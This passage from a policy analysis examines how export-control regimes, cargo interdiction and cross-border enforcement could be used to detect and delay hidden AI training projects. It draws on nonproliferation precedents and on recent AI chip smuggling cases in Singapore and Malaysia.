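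Intercepting only some of the shipments is also less effective against chips than against centrifuges. Khan's deal with Libya was for a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed around a million parts, and a shortage of one essential part could hold up the whole plant. An AI project that loses some of its chips can still use the rest. If ports seized a fifth of a project's 10,000 H100s, the twelve-day training run described earlier would take about fifteen days, assuming the remaining chips worked as efficiently. If they seized half, it would take about 24 days. Chips are also easy to divide among many small consignments, each valuable enough to send by air.

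Interdiction would be more effective against a sponsor that was still short of hardware and had few suppliers. Repeated seizures could raise its costs, frighten off brokers and expose other buyers. They might also give allies several more months to look for the building that houses the project.

### What no port can stop

Some of what an AI project needs never travels as cargo. Someone can copy model weights over a network or carry them on a small drive, and a researcher can email an algorithm or memorize it. If someone found a way to train general AI on modest hardware, there might be no unusual shipment for port inspectors to notice.

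A project can also rent computing power. Its engineers might sit in one country and use chips in another that a cloud company had bought legally. Only data would cross the border, so a navy or a customs service could do nothing useful, though the cloud company could close the account. Navies and customs services could also do little once the chips had reached the smelter, or if the sponsor had bought them from a factory in its own country.

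Because of these limits, an AI version of the initiative could delay a project that depended on imported chips only if the warning came while the chips were in transit. It would offer little protection against stolen weights or a project that already had the chips it needed.

### What could carry over to AI

The most useful parts to copy are those that save time. Each participating government could name an official who answers at any hour and has the authority to hold a container. In the smelter example, B would then know whom to call in C once A agreed to the warning. A would still control its intelligence, but it could approve the wording of a bare tip in advance.

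Exercises would show whether this worked. C's customs service could practise on a shipment of servers with false papers to find out whether its officers recognised the hardware, who had to sign the order, and whether a court would accept the stated reason. The 26 countries that sent experts to the Tokyo exercise in 2025 practised for weapons cargoes, but some of the same officials would handle chips.

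Boarding agreements would need more adaptation. New ones would have to list chips, since the existing agreements concern weapons and related materials. Searching a loaded container ship at sea for one crate of servers would also be awkward, when the crew could unload the crate at the next port. An agreement on ports and airports would therefore be more useful. For example, C could promise in advance to hold a suspect consignment for 48 hours unless a named official refused within four hours. The countries that asked for the search could agree to pay for the delay if the suspicion turned out to be groundless, which would make C more willing to help and the other countries more careful about asking.

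Ports would also need a way to let most chip shipments through without inspection. In June 2026, the US State Department announced a related pilot in Panama under Pax Silica, its programme on AI supply chains with allied and partner countries. According to The Tribune's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026), the planned platform would record the origin of chips and other AI goods and speed vetted shipments through customs. Its stated purpose is to make trade faster and more secure, not to find hidden AI projects, but it could help find them by giving customs officers more time to inspect unvetted shipments. Smugglers would then have a strong reason to get a front company vetted, so the platform would need intelligence about buyers as well as records of the goods.

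## The Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Governments can also stop a shipment before it leaves the factory by refusing the exporter a licence. The buyer may then order the same goods from a country with looser rules, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has warned. The Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group try to prevent this. When one member refuses an export, it sends the others a denial notice, and they promise not to approve the same sale without first consulting the member that refused it. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a country that refused a suspicious chip order could warn the countries where the buyer might go next.

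### Why suppliers formed the groups

In April 1984, after a United Nations mission had investigated Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, several governments began to require export licences for some of the chemicals used to make such weapons. According to *Australia Group (AG)*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI, there was very clear evidence that Iraq had obtained much of its material from the international chemical industry. But the new rules differed from country to country, and buyers tried to exploit the differences. Australia proposed that the governments coordinate their rules, and in June 1985 fifteen countries met with the European Commission in Brussels. The Australia Group later extended its work to biological weapons.

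The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of India's nuclear test of 1974, which showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. The group gives its own history in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated in May 2026. The suppliers published guidelines in 1978 but were then inactive until 1991, largely because France would not require buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. Britain had information as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying goods no supplier controlled, but without a working forum it needed several years to coordinate controls on a few of them with other suppliers.

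Evidence of Iraq's secret nuclear programme revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iraq had bought uncontrolled goods with civilian uses and used them to build equipment that the group's guidelines covered. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, members agreed to control exports of such dual-use goods and to notify one another of exports they refused.

Both groups are informal. Members make political promises, decide by consensus and carry out their decisions through their own laws. Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group and provides its secretariat. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no secretariat or general budget, so Japan's mission in Vienna handles its documents and the United States runs the system members use to share information.

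### One refusal, step by step

Suppose a trading company orders six reactor vessels from a Belgian manufacturer and says they are for a pesticide plant. The vessels are on the Australia Group's list because they could also be used to make nerve agents. The steps in this example follow the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015).

1. **The application.** The manufacturer asks the Belgian government for a licence. Officials consider whether the vessels suit the stated use, who the middlemen are, and whether anyone has refused this buyer before.
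2. **The refusal.** Belgium's intelligence service reports that the pesticide plant doesn't exist. Under the guidelines, Belgium should refuse if it judges that the vessels are meant for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion. The decision is Belgium's alone.
3. **The denial notice.** Belgium tells the other members what it refused and to whom. Nothing in the guidelines obliges it to explain how it learned about the plant.
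4. **The second application.** The buyer tries a Japanese manufacturer. A Japanese official finds Belgium's notice and has to decide whether the new sale is "essentially identical". For equipment, this means "the same or similar specifications and performance being sold to the same consignee".
5. **The consultation.** If the sale is essentially identical, a licence "will only be granted after consultations with that participant". Belgium can explain its reasons, or rescind its refusal if circumstances have changed.
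6. **The decision.** If Japan still wants to sell, it can. Belgium has no veto, the group doesn't vote on the sale, and the guidelines set no penalty.

The no-undercut rule therefore only requires governments to consult each other. This still has some value, because Japanese ministers would be approving the sale after an ally had told them it feared the vessels were for a nerve-agent plant. If the vessels later turned up in one, the ministers couldn't claim that nobody had warned them.

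The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar rule for dual-use goods in 1992. The table compares the published texts, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), which cover specially designed nuclear equipment, and an older version of its dual-use rules, *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*.

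| | Australia Group | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for refusal | Intended use in a weapons programme or terrorism, or a "significant risk of diversion" | Use in a nuclear explosive or in uninspected nuclear work, or an "unacceptable risk of diversion" |
| Deadline for sending a notice | None stated | None stated |
| When a member must consult | Before approving an "essentially identical" export | Before approving a dual-use transfer that another member has refused |
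| Deadline for consulting | None stated | None stated for refusals |
| How long a refusal counts | Until it expires or the member rescinds it; no number of years given | While the notice is "active"; no number of years given |
| Can the second member still sell? | Yes, after consulting | Yes, after consulting |

The Australia Group's text mentions "agreed procedures" for the rule, so members may have set deadlines that they don't publish. The firmest deadline in the nuclear guidelines is for a different problem, when the IAEA's governing board finds that a country has broken its inspection obligations. Suppliers must then hold an extraordinary meeting within one month. That is quick for nearly fifty governments, but the twelve-day training run described earlier could finish before they met.

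### What a notice is worth as intelligence

A refusal costs the government's own exporter a sale, so other members have some reason to take it seriously. A notice of the refusal is also easier to share than the intelligence behind it because, like a sanitised report, it can name the buyer and the goods without revealing the source. But recipients can't tell from the notice whether the official had strong evidence or was merely being cautious, and they may find out only if they consult the government that issued it.

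A buyer can also evade the rule by changing its name. If the trading company orders the Japanese vessels through a new front firm, the consignee is different and Japan may have no duty to consult. The notice would help only if a Japanese official saw that both firms had the same owner or delivery address.

Notices can lead officials to count one source twice, as analysts did with Curveball. The nuclear guidelines call for particular restraint towards a country when more than one member has refused to supply dual-use goods to organisations there. If Belgium and Japan both refuse, however, Japan may have done so only because Belgium had, or both may have relied on the same American report. Each notice could state whether the sender had relied on another member's information, which would usually reveal little about the source.

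### Catch-all controls

No list can cover everything a weapons programme might buy. A catch-all control lets a government require a licence for an unlisted item when it may serve a forbidden use. Australia Group members adopted one in June 2002, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 2004.

Under the Australia Group's version, an exporter needs a licence if its government informs it that the goods may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that already knows this must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. The control therefore depends heavily on intelligence. A small company that makes ordinary pumps is unlikely to know who really owns its customer, and its government can't warn it unless someone has passed on that information.

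Catch-all refusals are exempt from the no-undercut rule. The guidelines encourage members to tell one another about relevant refusals, but a second member may approve the same sale without consulting the first. If Belgium refused to license some unlisted pumps because of an informant's report, Japan could approve the sale of similar pumps to the same buyer without consulting Belgium. The guidelines don't give a reason for the exemption, but members may have been unwilling to hold up ordinary trade whenever another government became suspicious. The exemption removes the duty to consult in the cases where a refusal is most likely to rest on intelligence about the buyer.

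### What members exchange at meetings

Members also discuss buyers that nobody has refused yet. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes the Information Exchange, where members share assessments of particular countries and of trends in illicit purchasing. In the Enforcement Exchange, customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers present cases, including how they detected a scheme and whether they could prosecute it. Technical experts meet separately to discuss new technologies.

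According to NTI, members also share information about suspicious enquiries to companies. This is useful because a buyer who gets awkward questions may never apply for a licence, so there is no refusal to report. If companies in four countries received similar enquiries in the same month, the pattern might reveal a purchasing network that none of the governments could see alone.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group holds a similar information exchange before its annual plenary, and its licensing and enforcement experts report to the plenary through the exchange's chair. The Australia Group usually meets twice a year. Meetings this far apart are better suited to explaining how smugglers work than to stopping a particular shipment. In 2006 the Australia Group agreed to develop a secure electronic system for sharing information, which could carry more urgent warnings.

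### Russia, China and candour

The Australia Group has 42 member countries and the European Union, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members. The membership lists in the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* and the IAEA document show that 41 countries belong to both. India is the only Australia Group member country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven Nuclear Suppliers Group members are outside the Australia Group: Belarus, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Russia, Serbia and South Africa. Countries can declare that they will follow the Australia Group's rules without joining, as Kazakhstan has done, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists neither Russia nor China among those that have.

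There is some evidence that this difference affects how the groups work. Brockmann reports that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has increasingly hindered the other export-control groups, and that the Australia Group has been the most consistent at agreeing changes to its lists. Its members can also criticise Russia publicly, as they did at their 2024 meeting when they condemned what they called its threat to use chemical and biological weapons in Ukraine. They could hardly have done this if the group needed Russia's consent for its statements. The Arms Control Association says that when a country applies to join the Australia Group, members consider whether they are willing to share intelligence with it.

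It is reasonable to infer that members speak less freely in the Nuclear Suppliers Group than in the Australia Group, but there is no direct evidence, because the discussions are confidential and no published record compares what the same country tells each group. An American official who knew that a Chinese broker was buying centrifuge parts for Iran would probably hesitate to describe the evidence with Chinese officials in the room. The official could instead tell a few allies separately and give the full group a vaguer account.

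Excluding Russia and China also has a drawback. Both can supply nuclear goods, and if they receive a notice, they may stop a sale that no Western government could prevent. An AI group would face the same choice with China. As a member, China might agree not to sell chips to a project that other members had refused, but it would also see notices about Chinese projects and could warn the people running them.

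### The exemption for India

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made comprehensive IAEA inspection a condition of supplying specially designed nuclear goods to any country that was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state. India did not meet the condition because it kept its weapons facilities closed to inspectors. When Russia sold India nuclear fuel anyway, the US government said the sale violated Russia's commitment to the group. According to GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a study of four export-control groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no direct means of stopping the sale.

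In July 2005 the United States and India issued a joint statement that opened the way to nuclear trade between them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group examined the question for three years, and in September 2008 it agreed to allow exports to Indian civilian facilities under IAEA inspection. India did not have to give up its nuclear weapons, but it had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept inspection of the civilian ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the group's export rules.

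The exemption is defensible, because members changed the policy openly and by consensus, whereas Russia had acted alone, and India accepted more inspection than before. But the group was founded in response to an Indian nuclear test, and the exemption gave India access to nuclear trade while letting it keep its weapons. Other countries had to give up the option of building weapons to get that access. A country with less to offer Washington would probably not have got the same terms.

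An AI group might well make a similar exception. Suppose members agree to refuse large chip exports to any country that won't let inspectors visit its data centres. A wealthy ally then offers to open its commercial sites but not a military one. If the United States wants the ally's investment or the use of its bases, it may press the other members to accept the offer. Once they do, officials will probably be less willing to send notices about that country, even if their evidence has not changed.

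### How well members report refusals

GAO found that the United States had not reported any of its 27 refusals to export Australia Group items between 1996 and 2001, though the group expected members to do so. Another member could have sold the same goods to the same buyers without knowing to consult the United States first. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, was the only one of the four groups GAO studied that set reporting deadlines, and about half its members missed them.

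The State Department replied that the study revealed no shortcomings that mattered for nonproliferation. GAO disagreed, pointing to Russia's fuel sale. The unreported refusals are harder to assess, since perhaps none of the 27 buyers tried another supplier. But the United States failed to report them while it was urging other countries to share more, which suggests that notices can go missing through neglect as well as secrecy. The figures are more than twenty years old, and outsiders can't check whether reporting has improved because the notices are confidential.

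GAO also credited the Australia Group with making chemical weapons more expensive to develop by cutting off suppliers and forcing programmes to use less efficient methods. It credited the Nuclear Suppliers Group with helping to persuade Argentina and Brazil to accept comprehensive inspections. But governments were also using sanctions and diplomacy, so GAO could not say how much the groups had achieved by themselves. In the Arms Control Association's *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*, an American official said that past experience showed the groups "are better than nothing".

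### Are the groups suppliers' cartels?

Many developing countries object that a self-selected group of suppliers makes rules for everyone else. Governments in the Non-Aligned Movement argue that they have already renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, and that the biological weapons treaty promises them the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes. China has taken the complaint to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted China's resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Brockmann reports that every Australia Group member voted against them or abstained. India abstained all three times, while Kazakhstan, which follows the group's rules without being a member, voted in favour.

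The Nuclear Suppliers Group replies that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and never decides on licences as a group. It says almost all refusals concern countries with uninspected nuclear programmes, and points out that most of its own members import nuclear goods on the same terms as outsiders. The Australia Group's secretariat makes a similar case in *Australia Group*, a chapter for the World Trade Organization. It says the effect on total trade is minimal and denies any intention to favour members' industries.

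These replies answer the literal charge of being a cartel, since neither group fixes prices or divides up customers. They are less convincing on fairness, because outsiders can't vote on the rules or examine refusals to see whether officials used a security concern as a pretext to protect a domestic company. An AI group would have more trouble with this objection because, as Brockmann notes, governments increasingly use export controls to compete economically as well as to stop the spread of weapons.

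### Three sample notices for AI

Neither group publishes its denial notices, so the samples below are invented. Their headings cover the details that licensing officials should compare under the guidelines. The samples assume that members have agreed to control all three items. The cloud contract is sized for the twelve-day training run in the earlier example.

| | Chip order | Cloud contract | Model weights |
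|---|---|---|---|
| Item refused | 1,250 servers with eight H100s each | Twelve days' use of 10,000 H100s | A copy of a named model, with the software to run it |
| Specifications | Chip speed, memory and connections between chips | About 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total; location of the data centre | FLOP used in training; broad results of safety tests; a code that identifies the file |
| Recipient | Trading company, its owner, the freight agent and the delivery address | Account holder, whoever pays, and where the engineers work | Receiving company and everyone who may copy the file |
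| Stated use | Medical imaging | Weather forecasting | Customer service |
| Reason given | The delivery address is a disused smelter | The payer also owns the trading company that ordered the servers | The company won't accept limits on copying |
| Details withheld | The engineer who reported the smelter | The customer's code and the price | The weights and the details of the tests |
| A later request is identical if | Similar chips would go to the same buyer, owner or address | The same owner wants a similar total from any provider | The same recipient wants this model or a modified copy |

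The chip order fits the existing system best because it has a model number, a quantity and an address, which an official elsewhere could use to recognise a second order. Including the owner and the address would also make it harder to evade the rule with a front firm.

Members would need a different test of what counts as an identical cloud contract. After a refusal, the customer could ask another provider for 2,000 H100s for sixty days instead of 10,000 for twelve days. Both contracts buy the same amount of computation, but an official comparing the number of chips might think the second request much smaller. The customer could also divide the work among several providers, though training one model across distant data centres is harder. Members would have to add up what each customer was renting, and only the cloud companies have those figures.

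Refusing a request for model weights is useful only while the developer controls the file. A weapons programme that gets one reactor vessel still needs a supplier for the next, but someone who gets the weights once can copy them. The notice could even do harm, since anyone who obtained it could use its description of the model's most dangerous abilities to decide which file to steal.

### Where the system would fail

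The Australia Group's members require licences for 89 chemicals used to make weapons, according to the group's *Activities*, and a laboratory can test whether a drum contains one of them. AI has no comparable agreed list. Members would have to choose a level of chip performance to control, then keep revising it as chips improved and developers learned to do more with less computation. GAO found that some members took as long as a year to put agreed list changes into national law, by which time a new generation of chips could be on sale. It also found significant differences in how members applied agreed controls, including those on high-performance computers.

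Governments could use catch-all controls until they agreed on a list. But if they copied the Australia Group's rules, refusals under the catch-all would be exempt from the duty to consult, so members would notify each other of these refusals without a no-undercut rule. A catch-all also has to specify a forbidden use. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, so Australia Group members know what they are trying to prevent. No treaty defines a dangerous AI project, and an official who feared losing control of an AI system might have to consult a government that considered the risk imaginary.

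The rule is also less useful when there are few sellers. Many companies in many countries can make a reactor vessel, so an agreement not to undercut a refusal helps stop a buyer from simply going to another supplier. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from American designers, and few suppliers elsewhere could replace them. If the United States refused a direct sale, a notice of the refusal would mostly help other governments watch for resale, provided they had the legal power to stop it. The rule could matter more for cloud contracts, because companies in many countries can buy chips and rent them out.

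Commercial secrecy would be a problem too. The Australia Group's *Membership* requires applicants to have a system for notices that protects commercial confidentiality. A notice about a reactor vessel reveals little that a competitor could use, but one about a cloud contract could reveal that a company was planning a large training run, roughly how large and when it would start. If the refusal was mistaken, the company would have lost the contract and the secrecy of its plans. Notices would be less harmful if only licensing officials could read them, but the officials might need outside engineers to judge the request.

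In 2002 the Australia Group extended its controls to technology sent by email, telephone or fax, so governments can in principle require a licence to send an algorithm or a set of weights abroad. Brockmann reports that countries differ in how they apply controls when companies store or share technology in the cloud, so one member might treat putting weights on a foreign server as an export that needs a licence, while another might not. Some know-how also spreads without any licence. If a developer publishes the weights or a researcher remembers a method, there may be no application for a government to refuse, and so no refusal to report to other members.

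### An AI group in 2025 and 2026

No government is publicly known to have proposed, in 2025 or 2026, an AI export-control group with denial notices and a no-undercut rule. Brockmann describes a trend towards national controls and agreements among a few countries on new technologies such as AI. He warns that the Australia Group could lose staff and attention to competing forums as a result, and he does not recommend a new group for AI.

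The Australia Group covers only chemical and biological weapons, and the other three export-control groups include Russia. These groups work by consensus, so Russia could block a control on AI chips in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which would otherwise be the obvious place for one. A few countries that make chips, supply chipmaking machines or host large data centres could agree on a control list sooner. They would have to invite others later, because buyers would look for sellers outside the group.

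Such a group could copy the denial notice almost unchanged, but it should add commitments that the published rules lack. Members could promise to send a notice within two working days, answer a request for consultation within five, and approve nothing in the meantime. They could also apply the no-undercut rule to catch-all refusals for a trial year, then count how often it delayed a harmless sale. Exporters would object to the delays, and a government might stop reporting doubtful cases to avoid the extra work. An annual count of refusals against notices sent, the comparison GAO made for the United States, would show whether governments were failing to report cases.

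## AI chip smuggling through Southeast Asia

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have responded by moving chips through Singapore, Malaysia and other countries. Stopping them takes much the same work as stopping supplies to a hidden AI project. Someone has to notice a suspicious buyer, tell a government that can act, and give it enough evidence to do so. The United States has a broader aim, which is to limit China's computing power whatever Chinese companies do with it. But the effort to stop chip smuggling is the closest existing example of AI counterproliferation across borders, and it has already led to arrests and a public disagreement between Singapore and the United States.

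### What American rules now forbid

In October 2022 the US government banned the sale of high-end AI chips to anyone in China. A year later it extended the ban to chips in third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that this wording left unclear whether renting out computing time counted. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips.

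In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it approved sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, with some conditions, according to *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

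The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Exporters now need a licence in two more situations:

- They know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
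- The chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau also dropped the category under which the Biden administration had planned to control exports of model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

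### How smugglers divert the chips

Erich Grunewald and Timothy Fist, in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), consider two routes most likely. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, order large numbers of servers directly from the manufacturers, and send some of them on to China. The second front is harder to expose because an inspector who visits will find a real data centre. Chinese sellers told reporters they relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

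Investigators who rely on company accounts may look for chips in the wrong country. Singapore made up 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, but according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*, a minister told parliament that goods physically delivered there accounted for less than 1% of the company's revenue. The remaining servers were billed to firms in Singapore and shipped elsewhere.

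### How many chips reach China

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, but the estimates range from 1% to 40%.

Nobody had counted these chips directly, so the researchers relied on news reports and online listings. Six news outlets had reported large smuggling deals, including a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. The researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called this figure patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could have been advertising the same chips, which would have caused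 the same kind of double counting that misled analysts about Curveball.

The estimate comes from a probabilistic model. The researchers chose a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. A computer picked a value from each range, calculated the total, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of results. In an invented example, ten front companies diverting 2,000 chips each would give a total of 20,000, while forty diverting 5,000 each would give 200,000. The spread is wide mainly because few of the inputs are well known. Journalists may also have found the most careless or the largest smugglers, so the known cases may not be typical.

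A later American prosecution suggests that the lowest figures are too low. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others over an alleged scheme to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the H100 order, that would be 50,000 chips. The conversion is crude because these servers held newer chips, and the charges are unproven. But if one network moved close to that many, a total of 10,000 for a whole year is hard to believe, unless most of the network's shipments came after 2024. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

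American investigators have had little money to find out more about the smuggling. The Center for a New American Security calculated that smugglers probably made more than twice the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual enforcement budget from three reported cases. It recommended making export enforcement a top priority for the US intelligence agencies. That could also give the other Five Eyes members more intercepts about smuggling.

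### The Singapore prosecutions

Singapore's best-known case began with an anonymous tip. In February 2025, police and customs officers arrested nine people in raids and charged three of them: Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming. Home affairs minister K Shanmugam said the next month that neither the United States nor any other country had requested the investigation, according to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*.

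Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes alone, so prosecutors charged the men under Singapore's fraud law instead of with breaking American rules. In the main charges, prosecutors allege that executives of the Aperia group of companies told the server suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison. Like the customs offence that let Taiwan search a North Korean ship, it allows officials to act without proving what the goods were for.

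Prosecutors may be able to win without proving where the servers ended up. If Aperia was reselling servers it had promised to use itself, the promise could be false whether the servers stayed in Malaysia or went on to China. Investigators knew that the servers had gone to Malaysia, but not whether they had stayed there, and Singapore asked the Malaysian and American authorities for information. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Two companies linked to him had allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia, worth more than $100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which relays Singaporean reports. The authorities have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

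The case is moving slowly. Prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, in April 2026 and four companies in July, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. With the two companies charged in November, the total is now five people and six companies. Wei and the Aperia companies contest all the charges. The Straits Times reported their lawyers' argument that the deals involved suppliers and customers in several countries and had to comply with the rules of each. Shi and his companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027, nearly two years after the first arrests.

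A tip from someone inside or close to the trade thus did what no known government warning had done. CNAS had proposed an American programme that would pay such whistleblowers a share of the penalties. An informant in Singapore or Malaysia would also need protection at home, where the smugglers might be neighbours or employers.

### Two investigations of Megaspeed

American and Singaporean officials have also both investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The US Departments of Justice and Commerce issued a joint statement on the case (Department of Justice, 2026), and Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs separately published *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

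| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs begin investigating several companies, including Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its sales records | |
| 24 June 2025 | Export-control agents visit Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Officials learn for the first time that Washington is interested in the company; police interview Huang and take her passport |
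| July 2025 | | Officials ask for American help in getting information from Super Micro |
| September 2025 onwards | | Police repeat the request to the Justice Department and the FBI |
| February 2026 | | Police find too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations, warn her for giving inaccurate information, and return her passport |
| November 2026 | The departments say that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation | The ministry says that police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people |

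The two accounts give compatible dates but describe the cooperation differently. The American statement says the June visit took place in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement, and doesn't mention Singapore's requests. The Singaporean ministry says it had received "limited information or assistance" about Super Micro. For more than four months, Singapore didn't know that it and the United States were investigating the same company. An early exchange of names might have let the Americans share purchase records while the Singaporeans traced the local firms.

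Singapore needed help because only part of the evidence was in the country. The servers had passed through on their way to Malaysia, so Singapore's police had to compare the exporters' declarations with records in the countries the servers came from and went to. Super Micro had provided limited cooperation, and the police had to rely on American authorities to obtain more.

The Justice Department hasn't publicly explained its side. It charged Super Micro's co-founder less than three weeks after Huang left Singapore, so it may have been protecting its own investigation. That would be a normal reason for prosecutors to hold back, but it would still have left Singapore to decide what to do about Huang without evidence that might have mattered.

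The United States may also have had secret intelligence about Huang. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, CNN reported that US officials disagreed over evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. The public accounts don't reveal when the United States obtained this evidence or whether it told Singapore.

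Sharing information with a partner does not guarantee quick action in Washington either. In a letter, Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings. Cantwell is an opposition politician, but the department's own dates show that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only in June 2025, after an investigation that had begun the year before.

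### A warning without the power to act

A partner that receives a good warning may still lack the legal power to stop the shipment. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, which compared the powers of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. All six could require licences for advanced AI chips as a class, but they had much less power to act against a particular buyer or use.

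The United States can put a company on its Entity List, after which exporters need a licence to sell it controlled goods. The European Union and its members had no equivalent list and had to use sanctions. Japan's list covered only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Allies' catch-all controls had similar limits, with a possible exception in the EU. If the United States warned Japan that a civilian company was training a system its developers might not be able to control, Japanese officials might believe the warning but have no legal ground to act on it.

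US export controls reach further than those of its allies. The United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, and according to CSIS, its December 2024 rules applied that authority to effectively every chip in the world. The United States can therefore punish a Malaysian company or cut off its future supplies, but US law doesn't give Malaysian customs officers the right to open shipments.

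CSIS didn't study Singapore or Malaysia. Malaysia has since given its officials a more useful power. In July 2025, its trade ministry introduced a permit rule for the export, transit and transhipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin, although The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* gives the year as 2026. Officials no longer have to know what the chips are for, because moving them without a permit is an offence. If state C in the smelter example had such a rule, its customs service could act on a tip alone by asking to see the permit. The rule would not help if C's officials had granted a permit to a front company, or if the chips stayed in Malaysia and someone abroad rented them.

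Malaysia also lacks information about rentals. In November 2026 its trade ministry had no details from data centres about their customers in China. Companies that rent out space for other people's servers often can't tell who ends up using them. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many controlled chips they import. The government expects to present a bill on data centres in 2027. Investigators could use those records to look for a hidden AI project by comparing a site's declared chips with the power it draws.

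CSIS points out that legal power isn't enough by itself. Japan and the Netherlands used existing laws to restrict chipmaking machines in 2023, but they announced the restrictions in March and didn't enforce them until July and September. Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime, importing $5 billion of such machines in June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. An AI project whose sponsor learned of a future ban could also stock up before it took effect.

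### What partners stand to lose

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese AI companies. Malaysia could therefore lose jobs and investment if it closed a suspicious data centre, while most of the security benefit would go to the United States.

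The total cost may be smaller than the investment figures suggest. The bank CIMB estimated that the new American rule could lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That was its worst case, with data centres disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction postponed. Malaysia's economy was growing at around 5%. But the losses would fall on particular builders and lenders, who therefore have a strong reason to lobby against the rule.

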